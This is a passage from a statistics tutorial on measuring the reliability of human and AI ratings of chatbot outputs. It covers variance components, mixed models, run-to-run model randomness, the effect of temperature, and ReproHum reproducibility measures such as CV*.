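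|---|---|---|
| Differences between pictures | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Severity | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Stable taste | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Remaining error, mainly occasion noise | 0.65 | 0.48 |

After one session, Leder and colleagues would have known the sum of the last two rows (2.00 for artworks and 1.16 for faces), but not how much of it was lasting taste. For artworks, lasting taste made up two-thirds of the sum, compared with 30% in the invented example.

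Two correlations give a quick check on how much of one rater's variance comes from stable taste. In the previous section, a rater's scores correlated 0.61 with the same rater's repeat scores and 0.44 with another rater's. The gap of 0.17 is the share due to stable taste (0.30 / 1.80). Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, found a self-correlation of 0.62 and a between-rater correlation of 0.37 when people rated how dominant unfamiliar faces looked, compared with 0.87 and 0.79 for ratings of gender. So people had lasting personal views about dominance but largely shared a standard for gender.

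Under both methods, a score repeated from memory would look like stable taste. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* reports that memory contributed little to repeated ratings of how beautiful images were, but chatbot answers may be easier or harder to remember than images.

### Fitting a mixed model

The hand calculation needs complete data, and real raters skip items and drop out. Researchers therefore usually fit a *mixed model*, a regression with two kinds of effects. It estimates each *fixed effect* individually, such as the average change between two sessions. It treats *random effects*, such as the severities of the individual raters, as draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they vary. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model for the invented example is:

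`score ~ session + (1 | output) + (1 | rater) + (1 | output:rater)`

The three terms in brackets stand for output quality, severity and stable taste, and the residual is occasion noise. lme4 estimates the variances by *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which chooses the values that make the observed scores most probable, correcting for having estimated the fixed effects from the same data. With only one round of ratings, the taste term has to be left out because there would be as many tastes to estimate as scores, and lme4 stops with an error.

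Leder and colleagues found that REML and mean squares give practically the same estimates on complete data. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on AI raters that uses simulated data, the components from the two methods matched to three decimals. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random then changed no component by more than 0.001.

A `(1 | rater:session)` term can be worth including to account for a rater who is in a harsh mood throughout the second session. The simple score model has no such term because it treats the noise in each rating as independent. A mood that lasts all session affects all the rater's scores in that session, so it doesn't average out over the outputs. Leder and colleagues included the term and estimated its variance at only 0.03 for both artworks and faces.

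Leaving out the raters' identities is much worse. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares simulations that track each rater's behaviour across items with ones that draw raters separately for each item. Tracking the raters produced higher p-values, so the same differences looked less certain. It also raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one measure for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations.

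### Reliability for ranking and for absolute scores

With the components in hand, the company can predict the reliability of an output's average score for any number of raters and repeats, as long as every rater scores every output:

ranking error = stable taste / raters + occasion noise / (raters × repeats)

absolute error = ranking error + severity / raters

reliability = output quality / (output quality + error)

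"Repeats" means the number of times each rater scores each output, including the first. The coefficient that uses ranking error is the *generalizability coefficient*, and the one that uses absolute error is the *dependability coefficient*. Severity doesn't affect the ranking here, but it matters if the company wants to say that an answer deserves at least a 5, or to compare this year's scores with those from last year's raters.

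For four raters who each score every output once, the figures are:

ranking: 0.80 / (0.80 + 1.00/4) = 0.76

absolute: 0.80 / (0.80 + 1.40/4) = 0.70

The gap between reliability for ranking and reliability for absolute scores can be much wider. In *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (Talbot, 2017), three raters scored 60 people's answers to five classroom scenarios, to measure their knowledge of teaching. On one of the two scales, reliability was 0.48 for ranking the people and 0.30 for absolute scores. The gap came mainly from differences in difficulty between scenarios, which accounted for 42% of the variance, compared with 2% for differences in rater severity. A score therefore meant little without knowing which scenarios the person had answered.

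### More raters or more repeats

Four ratings of each output can come from four people or from one person four times. The formulas give these reliabilities for the invented example:

| Design | Ratings per output | Ranking | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| One rater, four times | 4 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Two raters, twice | 4 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four raters, once | 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
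| Four raters, twice | 8 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Eight raters, once | 8 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

When one rater scores each output four times, the reliability of the ranking is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.70/4). Only the occasion noise is divided by four, because the rater's taste is the same in every repeat. Even with a thousand repeats, reliability would not exceed 0.80 / 1.10, or 0.73, which is still lower than when four raters each score the outputs once.

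An older shortcut misses this. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of *k* ratings from the reliability *R* of one:

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

From a single-rating reliability of 0.44, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.76 for four ratings. This is correct if four raters give one rating each but too high if one rater gives all four, because the formula assumes that extra ratings reduce all of the error equally. Brennan shows the same problem with essay topics, where three topics and two raters give a reliability of 0.74. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.85 for six topics, but the components give 0.82 because adding topics doesn't reduce the error from raters' tastes.

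To predict the benefit of more *raters*, though, the company doesn't need repeat ratings. Adding people averages out taste and occasion noise together, so the company only needs to know that the two add up to 1.00. To predict the benefit of repeats, it needs to know the size of each. If the 1.00 consisted of 0.95 taste and 0.05 occasion noise, one person rating four times would reach only 0.45. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 0.74. The components for abstract art are closer to the first case. By the same formulas, one woman rating the artworks four times would reach 0.23, and four women rating them once each would reach 0.48.

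All of this assumes that the company wants its results to hold for other raters like these four. Suppose instead that the four are a permanent panel and their judgement is the standard. In Brennan's terms the raters are then a *fixed* facet, and the panel's average taste counts as part of what the company is measuring:

(0.80 + 0.30/4) / (0.80 + 0.30/4 + 0.70/4) = 0.83

This coefficient uses the same ratings that gave 0.76, but it supports a narrower claim about only what these four people prefer. Fixing the topics in Brennan's example raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.88 in the same way. For a single rater, the coefficient is the self-correlation of 0.61. A single round of ratings isn't enough to calculate these fixed-rater figures, because they require separate estimates of taste and occasion noise.

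Kishore's tutorial shows how much the two readings can differ. In its simulated data, three AI models score 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The runs correspond to a human rater's repeats, and the models to different raters. The repeated runs agree closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of one run by one model is only 0.74 if other models and wordings would have been equally acceptable. Five runs of that model raise it to 0.78, while one run by each of the three models raises it to 0.87 with only three calls.

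Kishore chose the sizes of the effects, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't measurements of real AI models. The simulation also makes all three models favor longer answers more than human raters do. The method cannot detect this flaw because the models share it, so it looks like a real difference between the answers and raises the reliability.

### Few raters, coarse scales and negative estimates

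The components are estimates, and severity is usually the least precise. The company has 200 outputs but only four raters, so it estimates severity from four averages. The estimate of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 5.6. For a new panel of four raters scoring once, the absolute reliability could therefore be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.74. The ranking reliability doesn't involve severity, and its range is much narrower, roughly 0.7 to 0.8. In Kishore's simulation, the severity variance for three models is similarly uncertain, at 0.077 with an interval of 0.02 to 4.1.

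*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study of the factors that will vary in practice before choosing a design. This is sensible, but a pilot with three human raters gives almost no information about how much strictness varies between raters. A researcher who can't recruit more people can treat the raters as fixed and limit the conclusions to them.

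Scales with few points cause a different error. Suppose a lenient rater usually scores two points above a strict one on a seven-point scale. They give a mediocre answer 5 and 3, but an excellent answer 7 and 6, because the lenient rater can't go above 7. The mixed model will count the narrower gap as stable taste, as though the strict rater had a special liking for excellent answers. Repeating the ratings doesn't help, because the limit narrows the gap again the second time. Kishore advises reporting how the scores are distributed and checking the results against an *ordinal* mixed model like that of Chew and colleagues, which works on a hidden continuous scale.

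An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't. The stable taste estimate comes from subtracting one mean square from another, and in a small study the one being subtracted may be larger by chance. With the invented example's variances, but only two raters scoring ten outputs twice, this would happen about one time in six. Researchers usually replace the negative estimate with zero. lme4 never estimates a variance below zero, but it warns in these cases that the fit is "singular".

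With only three raters, a variance estimate of zero is still compatible with a modest amount of personal taste. Talbot, who used three raters, estimated the variance from raters favouring particular people as exactly 0 on one scale, and took this as a sign that the raters were consistent. They may have been, as pairs of them gave the same score 80% to 91% of the time. A clearly negative estimate in a large study is more worrying, because it suggests that something is wrong with the statistical model. For instance, raters might be deliberately changing their answers when they recognise a repeat.

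### Human and AI raters of student writing

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared human and AI raters on the same texts. Thirty college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained people and seven AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. They treated tasks and raters as facets (sources of error) in measuring student ability. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the reliability of the students' ranking was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

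The AI raters were less reliable mostly because they disagreed about particular students and texts. The last component, which covers whatever is left after all the others, was more than four times as large for the AI models as for the two people (0.31 against 0.07 for stories, and 0.40 against 0.09 for emails). Judged by severity alone, the AI models would have looked more reliable, because the variance in severity was smaller among them than between the two people (0.04 against 0.09 for stories, and 0 against 0.10 for emails). But severity doesn't change the order of the students, as Song, Lee and Jiao point out.

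Each rater scored each text only once, so that component mixes a rater's lasting opinion of a text with momentary noise. The AI models may have differed consistently in how they scored particular texts, or each might have changed its scores on a second run. The study also had only two human raters, so each figure for human severity is based on the difference between two people. The ten-point gap in reliability is plausible but far from exact.

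In the same study, the two human raters' scores for a single task correlated 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. When Song, Lee and Jiao treated the task as one of many that the students might have been given, the reliability of one rater's score fell to 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails. The raters agreed well about who had written the better reply to a given email, but the students' ranking would have been somewhat different with another email. Likewise, good agreement between raters on a handful of prompts is weak evidence of how two AI systems would compare on other prompts.

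### A rater variance of 0.0014

Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, had nine raters score code that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 wrote for 207 statistics tasks. Three raters judged the code itself, three judged whether it ran, and three judged its output. They used ten criteria in all and gave 18,630 scores from 0 to 5. To assess the raters, the researchers fitted this mixed model:

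score = AI model + criterion + severity + residual

The variance of rater severity was 0.0014, and the residual variance was 2.80. Song, Xie and colleagues conclude that the raters showed "a high level of consistency".

The first number shows that the raters were about equally strict, since their severities had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points. But the model has no term for the task or the piece of code, so its residual combines real differences in quality with stable taste and occasion noise. The two numbers therefore can't show whether the raters agreed about the code. If three raters drew their scores at random from the same distribution without looking at the code, their averages over hundreds of scores would be nearly identical. Differences in severity would be close to zero, and the rest of the variance would go into the residual. Three raters who agreed perfectly about code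 of very uneven quality would produce the same two numbers.

Three features of the study limit even the finding of equal severity. The three groups scored different criteria, so the criterion terms absorb any difference in strictness between groups. Code that ran without errors automatically received full marks for running, so raters could not disagree on those marks. Quality controllers also resolved inconsistencies in the scores before the analysis.

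The paper has better evidence of agreement elsewhere. The output quality scores, averaged over the three raters and three criteria, had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 5 is 2.5, and if the raters' scores had been unrelated, averaging them would have reduced that to 1.4 at most. So the raters must largely have agreed about which outputs were good, at least after the controllers had finished. We can't infer the same from the scores for the code itself, because nearly all of them were close to 5.

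Song, Xie and colleagues could directly separate differences in quality from disagreement between raters by adding a random effect for each piece of code on each criterion. Their existing data would allow this because it has three raters per item. To find out how much of the disagreement was lasting opinion, they would need some of the raters to score the same code again.

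## Telling random model output from an inconsistent rater

Suppose the company runs its insulin prompt again a week later and asks the same rater to score the new answer. The old answer got a 6 and the new one gets a 4. The rater may have become harsher, or random variation in the model's output may have produced a worse answer. If the company attributes the whole change to the rater, it counts any difference in quality between the two answers as rater inconsistency.

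This mistake would be large in the invented example. When a rater scores an unchanged output twice, the scores differ only because of occasion noise, which has a variance of 0.70. When the second output is new, the scores also differ because of its quality (a variance of 0.20, as explained below) and the rater's taste for that particular output (0.30). The company would estimate the variance of the rater's noise at 1.20 instead of 0.70, which is a standard deviation of 1.10 points instead of 0.84. It would estimate the rater's self-correlation at 0.33 instead of 0.61.

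### Frozen outputs and fresh ones

A *frozen* output is one that the researcher stores and shows again unchanged. A *fresh* output comes from running the same prompt again. What can change the score depends on which kind the rater sees:

| Second rating | What can change the score |
|---|---|
| Frozen output, same rater | Occasion noise |
| Frozen output, new rater | Occasion noise, stable taste, severity |
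| Fresh output, same rater | Occasion noise, stable taste, output quality |
| Fresh output, new rater | All four |

Using only frozen outputs causes the opposite mistake, because consistent scoring can hide how much a system's output varies between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Six combinations of agent and model each did the job 52 times under the same settings. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw.

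When the researchers re-ran finished programs from scratch, the scores changed by only about 0.0002. Scores from fresh runs of the same agent and model had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, about 50 times as much and more than the spread of 0.0095 between the averages of the six agent-model combinations. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Checking only the scoring would have suggested that the evaluation was almost perfectly repeatable.

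With human raters, the scoring is much noisier, so a company has to measure both sources.

### Separating the sources with pairs of ratings

To tell random model output from an inconsistent rater, the company needs several outputs per prompt and several ratings per output. It runs every prompt twice on each system, which gives 400 outputs instead of 200. The four raters score all of them, then score at least a random sample again later.

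The variance of 0.80 for output quality now splits in two. The *prompt* part, 0.60, arises because a system handles some prompts better than others. *Fresh-output variation*, 0.20, is the difference in quality between outputs that one system gives to the same prompt. (For simplicity, the two systems are about equally good on average, so the gap between them adds almost nothing.)

The company analyses one system at a time. From each score, it subtracts that rater's average for the session, which removes severity and any general shift between sessions. It then takes two ratings, multiplies what is left of them, and averages these products over all pairs of the same kind. If one rating is 1.5 points above the rater's average and the other is 1.0 above, the product is 1.5. If one is above and the other below, the product is negative. The average product is the *covariance*, and in the score model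 it equals the variance of whatever the two ratings have in common:

| Pair of ratings | What they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| A rating with itself (the total variance) | Everything | 1.80 |
| Same rater, same output, two occasions | Prompt, output, taste | 1.10 |
| Different raters, same output | Prompt, output | 0.80 |
| Different raters, different outputs to the same prompt | Prompt | 0.60 |

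Each row shares one thing less than the row above, so subtracting neighbouring rows gives the components:

- occasion noise = 1.80 − 1.10 = 0.70
- stable taste = 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30
- fresh-output variation = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

The last row gives the prompt part, 0.60. Without a second output per prompt, the company would not have that row and could not split the 0.80. When ratings are missing, a mixed model with a term for the prompt can make the same split.

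We can also check the statistical model with pairs of scores that the same rater gives to two different outputs for the same prompt. Their covariance should also be 0.60, because the model treats taste as specific to each output. A higher covariance, such as 0.70, would mean that part of the rater's taste is tied to the prompt. For example, a rater might dislike any answer about insulin that doesn't send the reader to a pharmacist. Having that rater score a second output for the same prompt would not average out this part.

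The estimate of fresh-output variation is fairly imprecise because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If all four raters score both outputs for 100 prompts on both systems, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.20 runs from about 0.11 to 0.29. With only 20 prompts, it runs from about zero to 0.40.

The company should generate both outputs before the rating begins, in separate conversations and with the same settings. It also has to make sure the system doesn't return a stored copy of its first answer. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the provider of a hosted model can change the software behind it at any time. If the company generated the second outputs a month later, the effects of an update could be mistaken for randomness. Raters should also see the two outputs to a prompt far apart, since an answer may look worse right after a better one.

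### How uncertain a system's average is

The components also show how far a system's average score could be off. Averaging divides each component by the number of independent draws behind it. Suppose there are *P* prompts with *m* outputs each, and *R* raters score every output *t* times. With severity set aside for now, the variance of the system's average is

prompt / *P* + fresh-output variation / (*P* × *m*) + stable taste / (*P* × *m* × *R*) + occasion noise / (*P* × *m* × *R* × *t*)

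The standard error is the square root of this sum. For 100 prompts, it gives:

| Design | Sum before dividing by 100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One output, one rating | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.80 | 0.134 |
| One output, same rater twice | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 1.45 | 0.120 |
| One output, two raters | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 1.30 | 0.114 |
| Two outputs, one rating each | 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 1.20 | 0.110 |

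The last three designs all need 200 ratings. A second output is the best use of the extra 100, because it averages out the system's randomness as well as everything a second rater would. The advantage over a second rater is small here because fresh-output variation is small. If the prompt part were 0.20 and fresh-output variation 0.60, the standard error would be 0.100 with two outputs and 0.114 with two raters. But with two outputs rated once each, a company cannot tell whether the raters or the system caused the noise. To find out, it has to use some of its ratings on frozen outputs.

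Research on human-rated text has used a shorter version of this formula. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, give the variance of an average over *n* judgements as

(output variance + annotator variance) / *n*

They measured both parts for automatic summaries of news articles. When crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 3, output variance and annotator variance were both 0.28, so noise-free raters would have halved the number of judgements needed. Annotators contributed a much smaller share of the variance when they edited the summaries instead and the score was the amount of editing. Annotator variance was then 0.07, and output variance was 0.18.

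Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, found a similar balance in machine translation. They estimated rater noise from repeated judgements of the same translation and subtracted it from the total variance to simulate a "perfect annotator" who always gives a translation its expected score. About 300 judgements per system from this annotator were as accurate as 600 from real annotators. Even this annotator would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a one-point difference between systems on a 100-point scale, because the translations vary so much in quality.

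Neither study split its components further. The output variance in both studies combines the effects of the prompt and the system's randomness, like the 0.80 in the invented example. The rater noise combines severity, taste and occasion noise, because the repeated judgements did not have to come from the same person.

### Severity that all of a system's scores share

The short formula treats every judgement as independent. Chaganty and colleagues concede that this isn't quite true, since they didn't control who rated what. A strict rater lowers the score of every item they rate, and adding more items does not average this out.

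In the invented example, severity has a variance of 0.40, so four raters add 0.40 / 4, or 0.10, to the variance of a system's average. All other sources together add only 0.0105 when each rater scores one output per prompt once. The standard error of the absolute score is therefore 0.33 points, compared with 0.10 without severity. If system A averages 4.3, a different group of four raters could easily give it 3.8.

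When the same four raters judge both systems, their severity cancels out of the difference between A and B. Using the same prompts for both systems similarly reduces the noise from prompts that are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from these differences. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, and neither system's answers vary at random, subtracting question by question halves the variance of the difference. For the company, the standard error of the difference would be 0.145 if the prompts that suit A were unrelated to those that suit B, and 0.095 if every prompt were equally hard for both.

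Severity does not cancel completely if raters favour one system. Suppose A always writes in a chatty style, which some raters like and others don't. In the simple model, a rater's stable taste applies to a single output and averages out over 100 prompts, but a liking for A's style affects every output of A. If raters' personal preferences for A over B have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, four raters add 0.04 / 4, or 0.01, to the variance of the difference. This would raise the standard error from 0.095 to 0.138, and using more prompts would not reduce the added variance. The company can check for this by calculating A's lead separately for each rater.

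### Prediction noise and data noise

Many evaluations use a program instead of raters to check answers, and studies of these evaluations measure the system's randomness directly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this randomness *prediction noise*, and calls the uncertainty from sampling a particular set of questions *data noise*. Prediction noise corresponds to fresh-output variation in the invented example, and data noise to the prompt part. Wang notes that researchers can draw independent answers from a model, whereas people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. Memory therefore complicates repeated ratings but not repeated outputs.

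Miller shows how much extra outputs can help. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance from the system's randomness is 1/6. Compared with one output per question, two outputs reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of outputs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

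Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in comparisons between pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make comparisons much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves about half of them must lead by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis uses one answer per problem and ignores that both models were tested on the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

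These results contradict Stanford AIMS Lab's view that randomness is usually minimal on right-or-wrong items because most models answer them deterministically. That view may hold for simple factual questions, but not for the mathematics and programming problems that Wang studied. Wang's figures all come from tests of correctness, so they don't carry over directly to human ratings.

Wang also shows that it is better to measure prediction noise by calculating the variance between runs on each question and averaging these variances. The common method, calculating the standard deviation of a few runs' overall scores, wastes information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. A company should therefore keep every prompt's score from every run.

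### Why setting the temperature to 0 is not a solution

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly they choose each one. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most probable token. Miller advises against using this setting to remove fresh-output variation, even though it seems to have no drawback.

In Miller's example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance from randomness is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. If the questions are true-or-false and the temperature is 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance from randomness disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4. The total variance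 for a single run is therefore unchanged, and averaging several runs no longer reduces it. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8.

Changing the temperature can also change how good the system is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Some systems can't be set to temperature 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, and *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models don't accept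 0.

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch, which the user cannot see or control, affects the order of the additions.

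Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these numerical effects are significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1.

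Thinking Machines sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix that makes a model about 34% slower on average. The fix makes a result easier to reproduce, but a company that always gets the same output still doesn't know how good the other possible outputs would have been.

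Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect scores. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual low-precision arithmetic, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and 1.0 point on MATH500. On AIME'24, 9.2 points is fewer than three problems. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on both tests. With higher-precision arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared for all four models.

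### Randomness in agents

Agents have more opportunities to diverge because every step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and agent software ten times each at two temperatures. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination and temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points based on a single run could therefore be due to chance.

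Most of the randomness doesn't show in overall scores, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel. DeepSWE-preview, run with different agent software than before, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would solve about 37% of the tasks in some attempts but not others. Unlike rater noise, this variation also matters to users, who usually see only one run.

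*AgentLens* (2026) shows the same pattern in an evaluation that combines judge scores with formal checks of whether the agent completed the task. Across five runs of GLM-5.1 with the same setup, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. Yet on 16 of the 32 test cases, the agent passed the formal check in some runs and failed it in others. These checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, so having the judge score the same outputs again would have missed most of the instability.

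Output is more stable on some tasks. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, and for 33 of the requirements the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs. Most of the larger figures come from open-weight models on coding and mathematics tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much a chat assistant's everyday advice varies.

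At the other extreme, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested AI models on office work in real business software. On an expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. A human rater who gave the two Qwen runs such different scores would have been right both times, because the runs themselves differed in quality.

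## Repeating a whole evaluation with new raters

A repeat rating differs from the first only in when it is done, whereas a full reproduction keeps the outputs and the written procedure but changes nearly everything else. New raters do the work months or years later, often for another laboratory, which has to guess any details the original researchers did not write down, such as how they answered raters' questions.

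Suppose that, in the invented example, another laboratory hires four new people to score the 200 stored outputs once, so that only the raters change. Under the score model, the difference between the two laboratories' averages for system A has a standard deviation of 0.45 points, almost all of it because one group is stricter than the other. If the original four raters scored the outputs again, the standard deviation would be 0.06. With new raters, A's lead over B would change by only about 0.10 points, because rater severity cancels out when one system's average is subtracted from the other's. In real reproductions, undocumented details may add to these differences.

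### Few published evaluations can be run again

Most of what we know about such reproductions comes from ReproHum, a British-funded project in which partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project looked for studies to repeat. The team searched two leading publication venues for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They were left with 116 after dropping the many papers that did not report a new human evaluation of system outputs, and those whose evaluation would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, ran over a long period or needed specialists such as doctors.

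About 5% of these papers had enough public information to repeat the evaluation. The team wrote to the authors up to three times and obtained missing details for 20 papers containing 28 experiments, but eight of those experiments still had gaps. As a check, the team randomly selected 20 more papers, containing 26 experiments. The number of participants was clear for 14 of these experiments, the instructions for three, and whether participants had any training for one. One of the 20 papers had enough information, again 5%, but with a sample this small the estimate could easily have been 0% or 15%.

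Even when the team got the details, it sometimes found reporting mistakes, errors in scripts and cases where researchers had manually intervened in a running experiment. It questioned whether some of the experiments should be repeated at all.

None of the reproductions that existed by 2023 ranked the systems in the same order as the original study on every criterion it tested. Most of these early studies were small, and later rounds had somewhat better results.

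### How the partner laboratories work

The results appear at *shared tasks*, events where several teams work on the same problem and compare their findings. The series began as ReproGen in 2021 and became ReproNLP in 2023. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report on the fifth round, which they expect to be the last, in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. The organisers offered 21 papers for reproduction. Partner laboratories submitted eight reproductions of experiments from six of them, and no outside team took part.

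For each experiment, two laboratories independently repeat one question from the original form on one dataset. Under a common procedure, they may not contact each other or the original authors, and they send any queries to the project's coordinators. They fill in a standard datasheet about the design before collecting ratings, follow a shared rule for fair pay, and present the old and new results side by side.

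In the first batch, the project tried to settle every unclear detail of the original. It later gave this up, judging it infeasible and reasoning that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences. Now, when a detail is missing, the laboratories draft a solution and the project team agrees on one version for both to use. This makes the two reproductions easier to compare. However, if the agreed version differs from what the original researchers did, both laboratories' results may differ from the original in the same direction, and their agreement will look like strong evidence against the original result.

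### The small-sample coefficient of variation

The project's main measure of how close two or more scores are is the *small-sample coefficient of variation*, or CV\*. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, took it from the science of measurement:

CV\* = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × 100 × *s*\* / mean

*n* is the number of scores and *s*\* is their standard deviation, corrected because small samples tend to underestimate it. A CV\* of 0 means the scores are identical, and higher values mean they vary more relative to their mean.

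Suppose system A averages 4.3 in the company's study and 3.8 in the reproduction. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so the researcher first subtracts 1 from each score to make the scale start at 0. This gives 3.3 and 2.8, with a mean of 3.05. The ordinary standard deviation of the two scores is 0.354. Dividing by 0.798, the correction for a sample of two, gives 0.443, which is 14.5% of the mean. Multiplying that percentage by 1 + 1/8 gives a CV\* of 16.3. With two scores, CV\* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean (0.5 / 3.05 is 16.4%).

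Without subtracting 1, the same two scores would have a CV\* of 12.3, because the difference stays the same while the mean grows. In a reproduction that Belz analysed, ratings of the clarity of football reports had a CV\* of 10.98 on the original 1 to 7 scale and 13.19 on a scale from 0 to 6. Starting every scale at 0 makes studies more comparable, but CV\* still depends on which outcome researchers count. In one of the 2025 reproductions, the share of definitions with factual errors was 16% in the original and 57% in the repeat, a CV\* of 112. If the researchers had counted definitions without errors, the shares would have been 84% and 43%, and the CV\* would have been 64.

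Two scores are also too few to estimate reliably how much a third would differ. For the football reports, the estimated standard deviation was 0.58 points and its 95% interval ran from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation can't be negative. A more conventional interval, which assumes the scores follow a bell curve, would run from about 0.2 to 15 points on a scale that spans only six points. Belz therefore advises at least three measurements, the original and two reproductions.

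After several rounds, Belz and colleagues began to call a CV\* up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. These bands describe what human evaluations usually achieve. In the invented example, two groups of four raters would typically produce a CV\* of about 12 even if the laboratories did everything identically, so a medium value doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

### Scores, sets of scores, labels and findings

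CV\* compares the scores of one system. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out separate tests for four types of result:

| Type | What is compared | Test |
|---|---|---|
| I | A single score, such as a system's average rating | CV\* |
| II | A set of scores, such as the averages of all the systems | Correlation between the two sets |
| III | Labels on individual pieces of text | Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
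| IV | Findings | Share of the findings confirmed |

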